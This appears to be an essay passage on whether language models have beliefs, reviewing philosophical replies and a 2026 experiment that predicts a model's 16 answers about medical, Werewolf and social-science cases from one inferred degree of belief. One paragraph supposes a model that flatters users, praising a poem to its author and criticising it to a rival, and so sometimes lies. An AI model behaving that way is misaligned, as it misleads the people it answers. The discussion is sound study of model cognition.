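Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that models have representations than that they have stable dispositions to act. Programs that write software make plans, test their work and try again when something fails, so it is natural to describe them as having beliefs and goals. But users set those goals, and many such programs start each session with no memory of the last. Small changes in a prompt can also produce very different behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein think may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires.

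They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation creates a different agent with its own beliefs and goals, so differences between conversations need not be inconsistencies. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variety. On this view, a model that praises a poem to its author and criticises it to a rival could have a fixed opinion of the poem and a fixed habit of flattery. Its changing answers would then be evidence that it sometimes lies, not that it has no beliefs.

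We cannot choose between these replies by observing only one kind of conversation. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with behaviour and vary its context systematically. They suggest changing the model's training, its standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available to it and how much of the conversation it can still use.

They borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists first studied the fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Likewise, a researcher who has never observed when a model flatters people may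 not know which activations to compare.

No conversation within the hour would expose Block's machine as a lookup table, so there are limits to what behaviour alone can establish. But one variation that Friedman and Duede propose is to change what the system has learned, which goes beyond conversation. Researchers could then use Davies's test, which a lookup table would fail, to check whether several answers change together after one correction.

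### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on the interpretationist idea. If a model has a degree of belief about some unknown fact, a single number should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions about that fact.

Nine models received 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game in which some players hide that they are werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the social science cases, it predicted which of two conditions in an experiment would produce the higher average result.

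For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decisions came in matched sets. For example, in one prompt they told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease, p, was at least 20%. In another, they offered a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. In a third, they made missing a patient with the disease four times as bad as screening one without it. The bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. Someone who only wanted the best average result would therefore treat all three prompts alike.

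The researchers assumed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the probability of a "yes" decision rises with z according to

> log odds of "yes" = a + b × log odds of z

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The constants a and b are fixed for each type of decision, and b is positive. The model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when the right-hand side is zero. If b is 2 and this happens at z = 0.2, the model answers "yes" about 75% of the time when z is 0.3 and about one time in six when z is 0.1. A larger b makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper.

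After estimating the constants from some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder took new cases, inferred z from a model's answers to one group of questions, and used it to predict the model's answers to the rest. They scored the predictions by how often these ranked cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the probability a model stated when asked was over 90% as useful for prediction as the z inferred from all its other answers.

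Some weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to recommend the equivalent screening, even though the prompts were matched. This doesn't necessarily mean they lacked a consistent degree of belief, because a cautious person might do the same. The strongest models showed little of this difference and came closest to the thresholds in their instructions.

For an interpretationist, the results are good evidence that these models have beliefs, at least about yes-or-no questions of this kind. They are much weaker evidence that one internal state produces all 16 answers. Two thermometers in the same room agree because they respond to the same temperature, and one number predicts both readings. A model could similarly use one mechanism to estimate probabilities and another to judge bets, with both responding to the same facts about the patient. A lookup table filled in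 by a consistent doctor would also pass the test. Smolin and Wilder do not try to settle whether beliefs need a particular kind of internal state.

A further experiment provides some evidence of a common cause. Two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each area, without having to give a number. The researchers collected five probability estimates after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a larger version with 20 pieces per case, a model's estimates generally predicted its decisions better when both followed the same piece.

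The weights and the facts of the case were the same throughout, so the thermometers cannot explain this improvement. The written reasoning must have influenced both the estimates and the decisions. A researcher can read and edit this common cause. By rewriting it, she could change what the model concludes about one patient in one conversation without changing its conclusions about others. The model would turn the new text into 16 answers using the same weights it uses for every other patient.
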